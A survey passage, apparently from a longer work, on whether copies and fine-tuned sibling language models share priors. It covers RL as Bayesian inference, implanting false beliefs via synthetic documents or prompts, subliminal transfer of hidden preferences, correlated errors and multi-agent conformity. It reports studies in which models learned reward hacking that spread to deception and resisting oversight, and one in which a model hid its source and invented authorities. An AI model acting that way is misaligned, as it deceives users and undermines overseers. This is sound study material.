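In reinforcement learning, a model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone would ruin the model, because if one text scored higher than all others, the best policy would be to write only that text. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model.

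Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability for a text x, π(x) the fine-tuned model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximize

E[r(x)] − β KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the texts that the fine-tuned model writes. KL(π, π₀) is the average, over the same texts, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

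The best possible π follows in four steps.

1. Combine both terms into one average. The objective is −β times the average of log[π(x) / (π₀(x)exp(r(x)/β))].
2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(x)exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and define π*(x) = π₀(x)exp(r(x)/β) / Z. These probabilities sum to 1.
3. The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π, π*).
4. The first part doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π*. So π* is the optimum.

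This has the same form as conditioning, with exp(r(x)/β) in the role of the evidence and division by Z as the rescaling.

Suppose β = 1 and the base model answers "yes" with probability 50% when asked whether a gearbox is faulty. One company fine-tunes it with a reward that is one point higher for "yes" than for "no". This multiplies the odds of "yes" by e, or about 2.72, so the resulting sibling answers "yes" 73% of the time. Another company's reward is one point lower for "yes", and its sibling answers "yes" 27% of the time. Fine-tuning shifts each sibling's log odds by the reward gap divided by β, which is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Ruth's failed test moved her log odds by 1.10, so each reward has almost as much effect as that test. With β = 0.25, the same rewards would put the siblings at 98% and 2%.

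The siblings' log odds differ by 2 whatever probability the base model assigned, because both start from the same value. So sharing a base model doesn't limit how far apart fine-tuning can move them.

### What is the reward evidence of?

In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues introduce a variable for whether a text is "optimal" and let the reward determine the probability that each text is. The distribution π* is then the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being optimal. In their example, the reward measures how inoffensive a text is, so the fine-tuned model writes what the base model would have written given that the text was inoffensive. The derivation does not require the text to be true.

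The two siblings therefore have a common prior over texts in a formal sense, but each has conditioned on the approval of a different company's raters. If the first company's raters are mechanics who opened the gearbox, their approval of "yes" is good evidence of a fault, whereas approval of "no" from a second group made up of car dealers who like to hear that cars are sound is evidence only about dealers. A Bayesian who knew this about the dealers would stay at 50% on the gearbox while predicting that they would prefer "no". Training changes the model's answer whether the raters are mechanics or dealers.

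A model trained on the sum of the two rewards would return to 50%, just as Ruth and Omar returned to 20% after exchanging a failed test and a pass. But the dealers' reward would have cancelled out real evidence from the mechanics.

Even when a reward favors true answers, exp(r(x)/β) works as evidence only if it is proportional to how probable the evidence would be under each answer. A developer who awards one point for a correct answer has chosen the number arbitrarily. Repetition also works differently, because a second independent failed test would move Ruth's log odds by another 1.10, while more training on the same reward only brings the first sibling closer to 73%. That 73% is how often the sibling answers "yes", which may differ from the probability it would state if asked.

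### Where training departs from the formula

A network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and training usually stops before reaching the optimum. The reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer, and the model being fine-tuned can learn to exploit its mistakes. People also disagree about what deserves a reward. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other. They also note that average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which their account doesn't yet explain.

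A more basic difference is that the formula treats every text separately. If all the possible answers to a question earn the same reward, their relative probabilities should not change under the formula. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one subject can change its answers on another. The formula also doesn't cover fine-tuning a model to predict a set of documents, which is perhaps the kind of training most like reading evidence.

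### Implanting beliefs with documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such documents to teach models false facts. For each of 24 facts, they had a language model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, usually for one fact at a time. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in the prompt and using "mechanistic editing", which changes the weights that seem to store a fact.

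They measured the depth of a belief in three ways.

- **Generality:** whether the model used the fact when it was only indirectly relevant. If they had taught it that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that its recent training had been false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
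- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations represented the fact as it represents true statements. They tested this with probes, including a stricter kind that they trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

Facts stated in the prompt influenced the model's behaviour but often stopped doing so when challenged. Mechanistic editing worked poorly. Training on documents often succeeded by all three measures, though the result depended on how plausible the fact was.

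| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Withstood challenge; the stricter probe detected none |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenge; the probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenge, but the probe detected it |
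| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the probe detected it |

The stricter probe used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe can also pick up quirks of the synthetic documents, so detecting an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Behaviour can also be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model believes what researchers tried to implant, since it may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context.

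Some of the results look Bayesian. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted well whether the fact would take hold, explaining nearly 60% of the variance on most measures. A fact typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts benefited from more. A Bayesian would also need more evidence to accept a claim that started with a low probability.

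Other results don't fit Bayesian updating. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made hardly any difference. A Bayesian would give more weight to the better source. Perhaps models also do this when sources conflict, but these documents all agreed. For the more plausible facts, going through a small set of documents many times also worked about as well as going through a large set once, although a Bayesian who remembers a document learns nothing by reading it again.

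This is a problem for siblings that try to settle a disagreement by exchanging evidence. The documents for one fact run to about 20 million tokens, far more than usually fit in a context window, and the trained sibling couldn't reproduce them anyway. In debates, the trained models often tried to convert their opponent by citing details from the invented world. So siblings that disagree because they saw different data, as Ruth and Omar did, may still be as unable to resolve their disagreement as Ruth and Ines.

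### Beliefs set by a prompt

An ordinary model that goes along with a false fact in its prompt will usually mention where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model treat such a fact as part of its existing knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a labelled field containing its fact. They then put a new false fact in the field and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the field. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so the rate may be lower for other kinds of facts.

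When Sutradhar and Roger asked about a fact's consequences, or for estimates that depended on it, this model used most kinds of fact nearly as often as models they had trained on documents about that fact alone. But it gave up its belief more readily than those models did when a user objected twice that reliable sources contradicted it. Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's activations and found that words such as "false" came up no more often for a false fact in the field than for a true one.

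In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the field. They set β to zero, so Korbak and colleagues' formula doesn't apply and can't be used to describe the result as a posterior. They acknowledge that this stage may have taught the model to hide its source without making it believe the fact more firmly.

Two copies of this model could have identical weights, receive opposite claims in their contexts, and each present its own claim as common knowledge. Someone who can see both contexts could easily remove the difference, which is just one line. But the copies would have trouble resolving it by talking to each other, because this model tends to leave out the source of its claim, so the other copy couldn't judge that source. In one published response, the model invented authorities to support the claim.

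### Do implanted beliefs affect later learning?

Fine-tuned models can differ in ways their current answers don't show, just as the fourth buyer shared Ruth's 20% but thought the test was worthless.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Afterwards, the model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, maintained this view in debates, and rated its own hacks more favourably.

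Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, where it learned to hack. Models that learn this often start to behave badly elsewhere too, for example by deceiving people or resisting oversight. This happened here, and more strongly with the documents than without them. On a combined score for bad behaviour, runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had broken the link between hacking and bad behaviour, the bad behaviour shouldn't have spread.

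Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a link the model hadn't already made, did work as intended. Models trained on them adopted those views once they had learned to hack. Adding an association seems easier than replacing one from earlier training. This is only an analogy to the fourth buyer, because bad behaviour isn't a probability and the later training changed the weights. But it suggests that siblings that give the same answers now can still respond differently to the same later training.

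### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can change a model's opinion on a subject that the fine-tuning data never mention. In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction about owls, on the remaining lists. Afterwards, the student also tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning.

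The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights could change freely, and 87% of the time when training was limited to a rank-one update, which changes each weight matrix in a single direction.

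In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues found that a larger β, which means a stronger penalty for leaving the original model, made a biased teacher's hidden preference transfer more strongly to students, although one might expect the penalty to protect them. They trained the students on pairs of ordinary answers that the teacher had helped to select, using a method derived from the same objective that Korbak and colleagues analyse. Keeping siblings close to their base model therefore doesn't guarantee that they keep its preferences.

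### Does it require shared weights?

Cloud and co-authors found no transfer through numbers between independently initialized models, and they offered a theoretical reason. Suppose a small change d in the base model's weights produces the teacher. This changes the outputs on the training prompts by Jd, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs moves in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. A student with different weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

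Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its new preference. Vectors from the model OLMo made it worse at predicting number lists from another model, Qwen, which would explain why preferences transfer poorly between models.

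Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the preference passes from teacher to student through accidental connections that both networks must share. They added the same random noise to the weights of both, and the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This supports their claim about accidental connections. But the teacher and student always had the same weights, including the noise, so the experiment couldn't show whether different weights would have prevented transfer.

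In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters did not transfer from a teacher model to a student with a different base model. The student, trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student. The same model reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the skill.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) disputes that shared weights are necessary for subliminal learning. The study used small base models, Pythia and OLMo, whose pretraining differed in the initial random weights, the order of the data or the data themselves. It counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. In every comparison, the count was far higher than expected by chance. The last column below gives the median rise in that probability, in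 percentage points, for only the students that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
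| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

These results contradict the claim that shared weights are necessary, but they support the weaker claim that shared weights make the effect much stronger. *Beyond Owls* tested a skill instead of a preference, and in only one pair of models, so its negative result is compatible with both claims.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in text the students had written. In this setup, students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. But the probabilities cover every token, including animal names, so the data is more closely related to animals than lists of numbers are. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names almost eliminated transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained between models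 that shared a base.

Tang and colleagues' results show that successful transfer does not prove that two models still have much of the same internal structure, including connections that mean nothing. It would prove this if transfer required shared weights, but similar training text seems to give unrelated models some structure in common. Number lists still have a much larger effect within one model, which suggests that siblings inherit something extra from their base. Neither explanation of transfer implies that siblings assign the same probabilities to claims about the world. What they inherit affects how training changes them. A company that fine-tunes one sibling on another's output may make the two agree more, even though the fine-tuned sibling has received no evidence for its new opinion.

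### Agents deployed by different principals

Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems describe a "prior selection problem" that arises because principals, the people or companies that deploy AI agents, may train them separately and for different purposes. The standard analysis of games with private information uses Harsanyi's common prior, but many priors about what another agent privately knows or intends are reasonable, and observation does little to narrow them down. Unless the principals coordinate, there is no reason to expect their agents to arrive at the same prior.

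Agents with different priors can end up in a conflict that a shared prior would have prevented. Suppose one agent threatens another with a loss of 10 unless it hands over 4. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat, and should pay if it thinks the probability is above 40%. A threatener that can commit itself will do so only if it expects the target to pay. If both put the probability at 30%, and each knows this, the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat. If both put it at 50%, the target pays. But if the threatener puts it at 50% and expects the target to do the same, while the target puts it at 30%, the threatener commits itself, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both.

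Building both agents from the same base model would not be enough to prevent this. The siblings at 73% and 27% began with the same probability but ended on opposite sides of the 40% threshold. Principals could instead agree in advance on how to calculate such probabilities from evidence both agents can see. Averaging the agents' stated probabilities would be a poor method, since the target would gain by understating its own.

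One can object that the real danger is not knowing the other agent's prior. A threatener that used 50% but knew that the target used 30% would foresee the refusal and make no threat. Equal priors are therefore enough in this example only because each agent also knows the other's prior. A threatener that knew only that the target came from the same base model would not know how the target's principal had fine-tuned it.

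## How similar are the errors of copies and related models?

Different contexts can make copies of a model diverge, and fine-tuning can do the same to models that share a base. How similar they remain is partly an empirical question. Researchers give many models the same questions separately, compare each answer with the truth, and check whether the models err on the same questions and in the same direction. If they do, a second model's answer adds less evidence than it seems to.

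### Thirty answers from one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities one can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The answers came from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven were versions of Qwen, and the others included Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b. Most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning, so the best current systems may behave differently.

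Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has an error of −1. The problems were hard for the models. Depending on the model, between 30% and 63% of answers were wrong by more than a factor of 100.

The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For two answers from different models, it was 0.591.

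A correlation can be converted into an effective number of independent opinions. Suppose each answer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of n answers has an error equal to the sum of their errors divided by n. Its variance therefore contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n², which comes to

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent answers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

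m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 30 answers with ρ = 0.906, the denominator is 27.27 and m is 1.10, so 30 answers from one model count as about 1.10 independent ones. Asking the model more times barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which also rounds to 1.10. Thirty answers from 30 different models, with ρ = 0.591, would count as 1.65 independent ones.

Compared with a single draw, averaging 30 draws reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% at best. If the draws had been scattered around the truth on every problem, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

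### How can the draws be independent?

The errors of different draws are independent in one sense, because each draw is a fresh random sample. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the model's average answer to a problem under the same prompt, the remainders of two draws had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, which is practically zero.

Suppose a model's average answer is ten times too high on half of all problems and ten times too low on the other half. On each draw, a coin toss doubles or halves the answer. For any one problem, the first toss doesn't help you predict the second. But if you don't know which kind of problem it is and learn that the first draw was far too high, you can be sure that the second was too.

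Let A be the variance, across problems, of the model's average error, and B the variance of its individual answers around that average. Then ρ = A / (A + B). In this example, A is 1 and B is 0.09, so ρ is 0.92. Averaging n answers divides B by n and leaves A unchanged.

The value of ρ therefore depends on how far the model's average is from the truth compared with how widely its answers scatter, so it won't always be 0.906 for copies. On 15 problems about the number of objects in a container, it was only 0.763. It would also be lower if a model's average moved closer to the truth while its answers stayed equally scattered.

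More scatter among the copies' answers doesn't make their average more accurate, however. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The typical spread of answers within a team of ten grew from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's average stayed much the same, and its error changed by about 1% at most.

Changing the prompt, by contrast, moved that average. Some models answered under two versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the error variance in six of them. The draws had no memories or documents to set them apart, so the errors of copies with different histories might be less similar than 0.906 suggests.

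### Do related models err more alike?

Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged each model's errors on each problem, then compared these averages between models. The correlation was 0.833 for models of the same family and 0.825 for models of different families, a difference that chance could easily produce. Models of the same generation had a somewhat higher correlation than others (0.871 against 0.824). Chance is less likely to produce that difference (p = 0.02), but the test was one of many exploratory tests.

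All these figures are higher than 0.591, partly because averaging removes sampling noise and partly because a few problems with enormous answers inflate them. With extreme errors capped, the correlation between different models' averages was about 0.65.

The family result provides little evidence about siblings. A family here includes, for example, the Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, which probably learned from similar text but did not start from one base model.

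Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that related models make more similar errors. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. A pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, which had 349 open models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

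These models date from 2024 or earlier. The first leaderboard included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and the second was mostly versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

The researchers estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to agreement on wrong answers, holding the others fixed. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The last row is the sum of three of the researchers' coefficients.

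| Characteristic of the pair | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same architecture | not available | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On the first leaderboard, two good models from different companies shared more mistakes than two mediocre ones from the same company. On the second, company and architecture mattered more.

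"Architecture" here means the network type declared in the model's software files. Falcon3 counts as a Llama by this definition, although another organization developed it. The +7.6 therefore mixes siblings with unrelated models of the same design, and the effect of a shared base model could well be larger. The 349 models include many siblings, such as several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, so someone could label the pairs by base model and estimate that effect from the same data.

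On the first leaderboard, Llama 3.2 90B, which can also read images, and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Meta having built the 90B model on the 70B one. But company names are not a reliable guide to which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and no one has publicly stated a connection between them.

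### Errors in forecasting

Copies and siblings will often have to give probabilities for future events, whose outcomes they can't remember from training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and a version of Claude Sonnet on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.771, with a range of 0.742 to 0.822. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

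The number is much weaker evidence for this than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, even the part nobody could have foreseen.

Suppose two people know nothing about the questions, and each tosses a separate coin to choose between forecasting 30% and 70%. If half the questions turn out yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are independent. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, for whom he cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison works only if the human errors came from the same kind of question.

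A better measure would compare the models' forecasts with a good forecast instead of with the outcome. The Metaculus community's forecast could be used, since its average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. One could then check whether the models differ from it on the same questions and in the same direction.

All three models in the study also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This similarity doesn't depend on the correlation. A common tendency to expect that things will happen is closer to a similar prior, but it can't come from a shared base model, because three different companies trained these models.

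### Failing on the same questions

On multiple-choice questions, two unrelated models will often choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini and Mistral Nemo, both from 2024, to GPT-5.6, from 2026.

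For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated how often this would happen if the two erred independently, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose the wrong answers to each question.

Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 25% of the cases where at least one is wrong (0.16 / 0.64). If wrong answers from other models match half the time, we would expect the pair to give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of those cases. The score is the pair's actual rate minus this expected rate, divided by the largest possible difference. A pair that gave the same wrong answer in 25% of those cases would score 12.5 / 87.5, or 0.14, about what Tieman and Markou typically found.

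This calculation does not adjust for differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model ever errs, and each model is wrong on 80% of the other half, independently of the other model. Each is still wrong 40% of the time overall, and their wrong answers still coincide half the time, but the pair now scores 0.24. As with the Fermi problems, errors that are independent on each question can be correlated across questions.

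Tieman and Markou also found that models with similar writing tended to fail together more. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, then used a compression program to estimate how many patterns each pair's responses shared, after allowing for how often each character code occurred. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 on the measure of failing together, and those with the least similar writing averaged 0.086.

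The relationship was modest but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and correlated failure was −0.216. Models that write similarly thus tend to make the same mistakes across different tasks. Similar training data or a common ancestor could explain both the similar writing and the shared mistakes.

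### Do correlated errors show a common prior?

Agents can have correlated errors without a common prior. Ruth and Ines began with different probabilities for a faulty gearbox, but if both see the same tests on many cars, every misleading test will push them both the wrong way. Agents can also have a common prior and nearly independent errors. Two surveyors might start with the same expectations about the heights of towers and then each measure one with their own instrument. If the instruments are good, the prior will hardly affect either estimate.

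Correlation also ignores constant differences. Ruth and Ines always stay 1.39 apart in log odds, however closely their errors move together. In the Fermi study, Mistral 7B's median answer was about 30 times too high, while Qwen2.5 72B's was about right. A high correlation between two such models would not mean that they gave similar answers. You can measure how far apart two answers are without knowing the truth, because it cancels when you subtract one error from the other.

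One pattern in the Fermi study resembles the effect of a prior. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the dividing line typically near two million. A Bayesian with only a vague idea of a figure would also pull her estimate towards what she considers a typical answer. But models from unrelated companies had the same tendency, and it explained only 17% of the variance in the median model's average errors across problems.

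The rest of the correlation has several possible causes, and the researchers could control for some of them.

| Possible cause | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Fortuna and Bertalanič removed 29 suspect problems | The models' typical average error fell by 5% |
| Bias towards middling numbers | They removed the linear trend with size | Different models' average errors still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 |
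| Similar ability | Kim and colleagues compared only joint errors and adjusted for accuracy | Effects of company and architecture remained |
| Tempting wrong options | Tieman and Markou used other models' errors as a baseline | Agreement above the baseline remained |
| Outcomes seen in training | Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models got right with near certainty | The correlation rose from 0.771 to 0.781 |

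The first control matters because a faulty answer key makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič could check four of the suspect problems independently, and the models were right about all four. However, their search could find only mistakes on which the models agreed. We also can't infer how much the correlation changed from a fall in the size of the errors.

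None of these studies has a control that separates shared training text from the other causes. Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text, because the community's average errors before ChatGPT's release correlated with the models' errors at 0.87 across five subject areas. But five data points are very few, and both sets of errors are again calculated from the same outcomes.

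None of the four studies isolates sibling models either. Only 3 of Tieman and Markou's 703 pairs are siblings, and Spiro used one model per company. A more direct experiment would be to fine-tune several models from one base and match each with an equally accurate model from another base. The researcher would ask them all for probabilities on the same claims, first with no documents and then with identical ones, and compare their log odds with each other instead of with the truth. Some of the Pythia models that Tang and colleagues used for subliminal learning were pretrained on the same text from different initial weights. Adding models like these would help to show whether any extra similarity between siblings came from the weights or from the text.

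## Do copies agree after exchanging opinions?

If copies of a language model were Bayesian agents with a common prior, they would come to agree by learning from one another's announcements. Each copy would adjust its opinion according to the evidence behind an announcement, regardless of how many copies repeated it.

Suppose five copies start with a 20% estimate that a gearbox is faulty. One reads a report that the gearbox passed a test and lowers its estimate to 8%. The other four each read a report that it failed and raise theirs to 43%. If those four read the same report, the group has evidence of one failure and one pass, and all five should settle on 20%. If they read reports from four mechanics who err independently, all five should settle on 87%. The copies announce the same estimates in both cases, so a copy that only counts how many others hold each opinion must get at least one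 case wrong. A single copy that had read all four mechanics' reports would announce 95%, and hearing that one estimate should also move the copy at 8% to 87%.

In *TRACE*, a proposal for recording the reasoning of AI systems, Chang and Chang (2026) say that applying Aumann's theorem to debate between models is "a modeling assumption, not a theorem". They argue that agents from one base model only approximate a common prior, and that the agents' opinions are so strongly correlated that they may agree whether or not a claim is true. Chang and Chang would therefore treat consensus as almost no evidence unless new evidence came in during the debate, an outside judge reached the same verdict, and the verdict survived changes such as a different speaking order. This seems a sensible default, but it rests on argument, so it needs checking against experiments in which copies talk to each other.

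### Four causes of consensus

Copies may agree because they have pooled information, as Ruth and Omar do when they exchange test results. They may also agree through conformity, where a copy adopts an answer because most of the others give it. Or a copy may copy just one other, perhaps because that one spoke first or gave a long explanation. Shared bias can produce agreement without any influence between copies, since identical weights can make them lean the same way from the start or react alike to similar conversations.

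These causes can operate together, and the final answer doesn't show which of them did.

### Agreement when there is nothing to learn

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid only if every agent held the same number and one of them had started with it.

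Each group had 4, 8 or 16 agents, all copies of either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. In 600 runs without an adversary, the groups reached valid agreement 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%), and most failed runs used up their 50 rounds. Merely warning the larger model that malicious agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

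These copies had different starting numbers but not different information, because no number was more correct than another, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. They could have succeeded in one round by all adopting the lowest proposal, but nobody had given them that rule. The result shows that identical weights don't guarantee coordination, even on a trivial task, but it isn't evidence against a common prior.

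Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) also studied copies in a task with no fact to learn, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They repeatedly paired agents from a group and had each choose one of two words. Both gained points if they chose the same word and lost points if they didn't. All agents in a group ran on one model and differed only in their memories of their last five encounters. To simulate groups of thousands, the researchers stored the model's probabilities for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from these.

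A single copy of GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A single copy of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

An early run of luck could decide the outcome in small groups. In large ones, luck averaged out, and the outcome depended on how copies of that model respond to a memory of mixed choices. The agreement of 1,000 copies therefore came from a shared bias, which nobody could have found by asking a single copy for its first choice. The game also rewarded agents for matching their partners, so it doesn't show that copies would follow one another on a question of fact.

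### What do other copies' answers add?

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. No copy had private evidence. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

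Copies that reconsidered alone changed their answers 37% of the time. Without this control, many of those changes would have looked like influence from other copies. Of the copies that kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 29.3% adopted another copy's answer when they saw only the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

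Across all the questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but reading used 57% more tokens. The equal accuracy is roughly what one would expect from copies that have no private evidence and therefore little new information to share.

Switching to the majority answer can be reasonable, however, because a copy that sees four others give a different answer has some reason to think its own was an unlucky draw. In another test, Hao and colleagues chose the four other answers themselves. Copies were right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Each added correct answer replaced a wrong one, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more support for the right answer and how much from less support for the wrong one.

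*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates switches to a better majority answer, which it calls informational, from harmful switches to a worse one. In groups of language models, a single switch of either kind could determine whether discussion helped or hurt. But the paper classifies switches by their result, not their cause, so a copy's switch would count as informational even if the copy blindly joined a majority that happened to be right.

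Accuracy alone can't show whether a model copied its answers either. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved 3% of problems from a mathematics contest on its own and 54% after an exchange with other agents, changing 70 of its 90 answers. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, changed 10 answers and improved from 70% to 72%. Llama may have recognized good solutions that it couldn't find on its own, or it may just have repeated them.

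### Yielding without giving up the premise

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal workings of models that conformed to a majority. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to say which country Mozart was born in, a model might first work out that his birthplace was Salzburg. The model answered once alone, then again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer.

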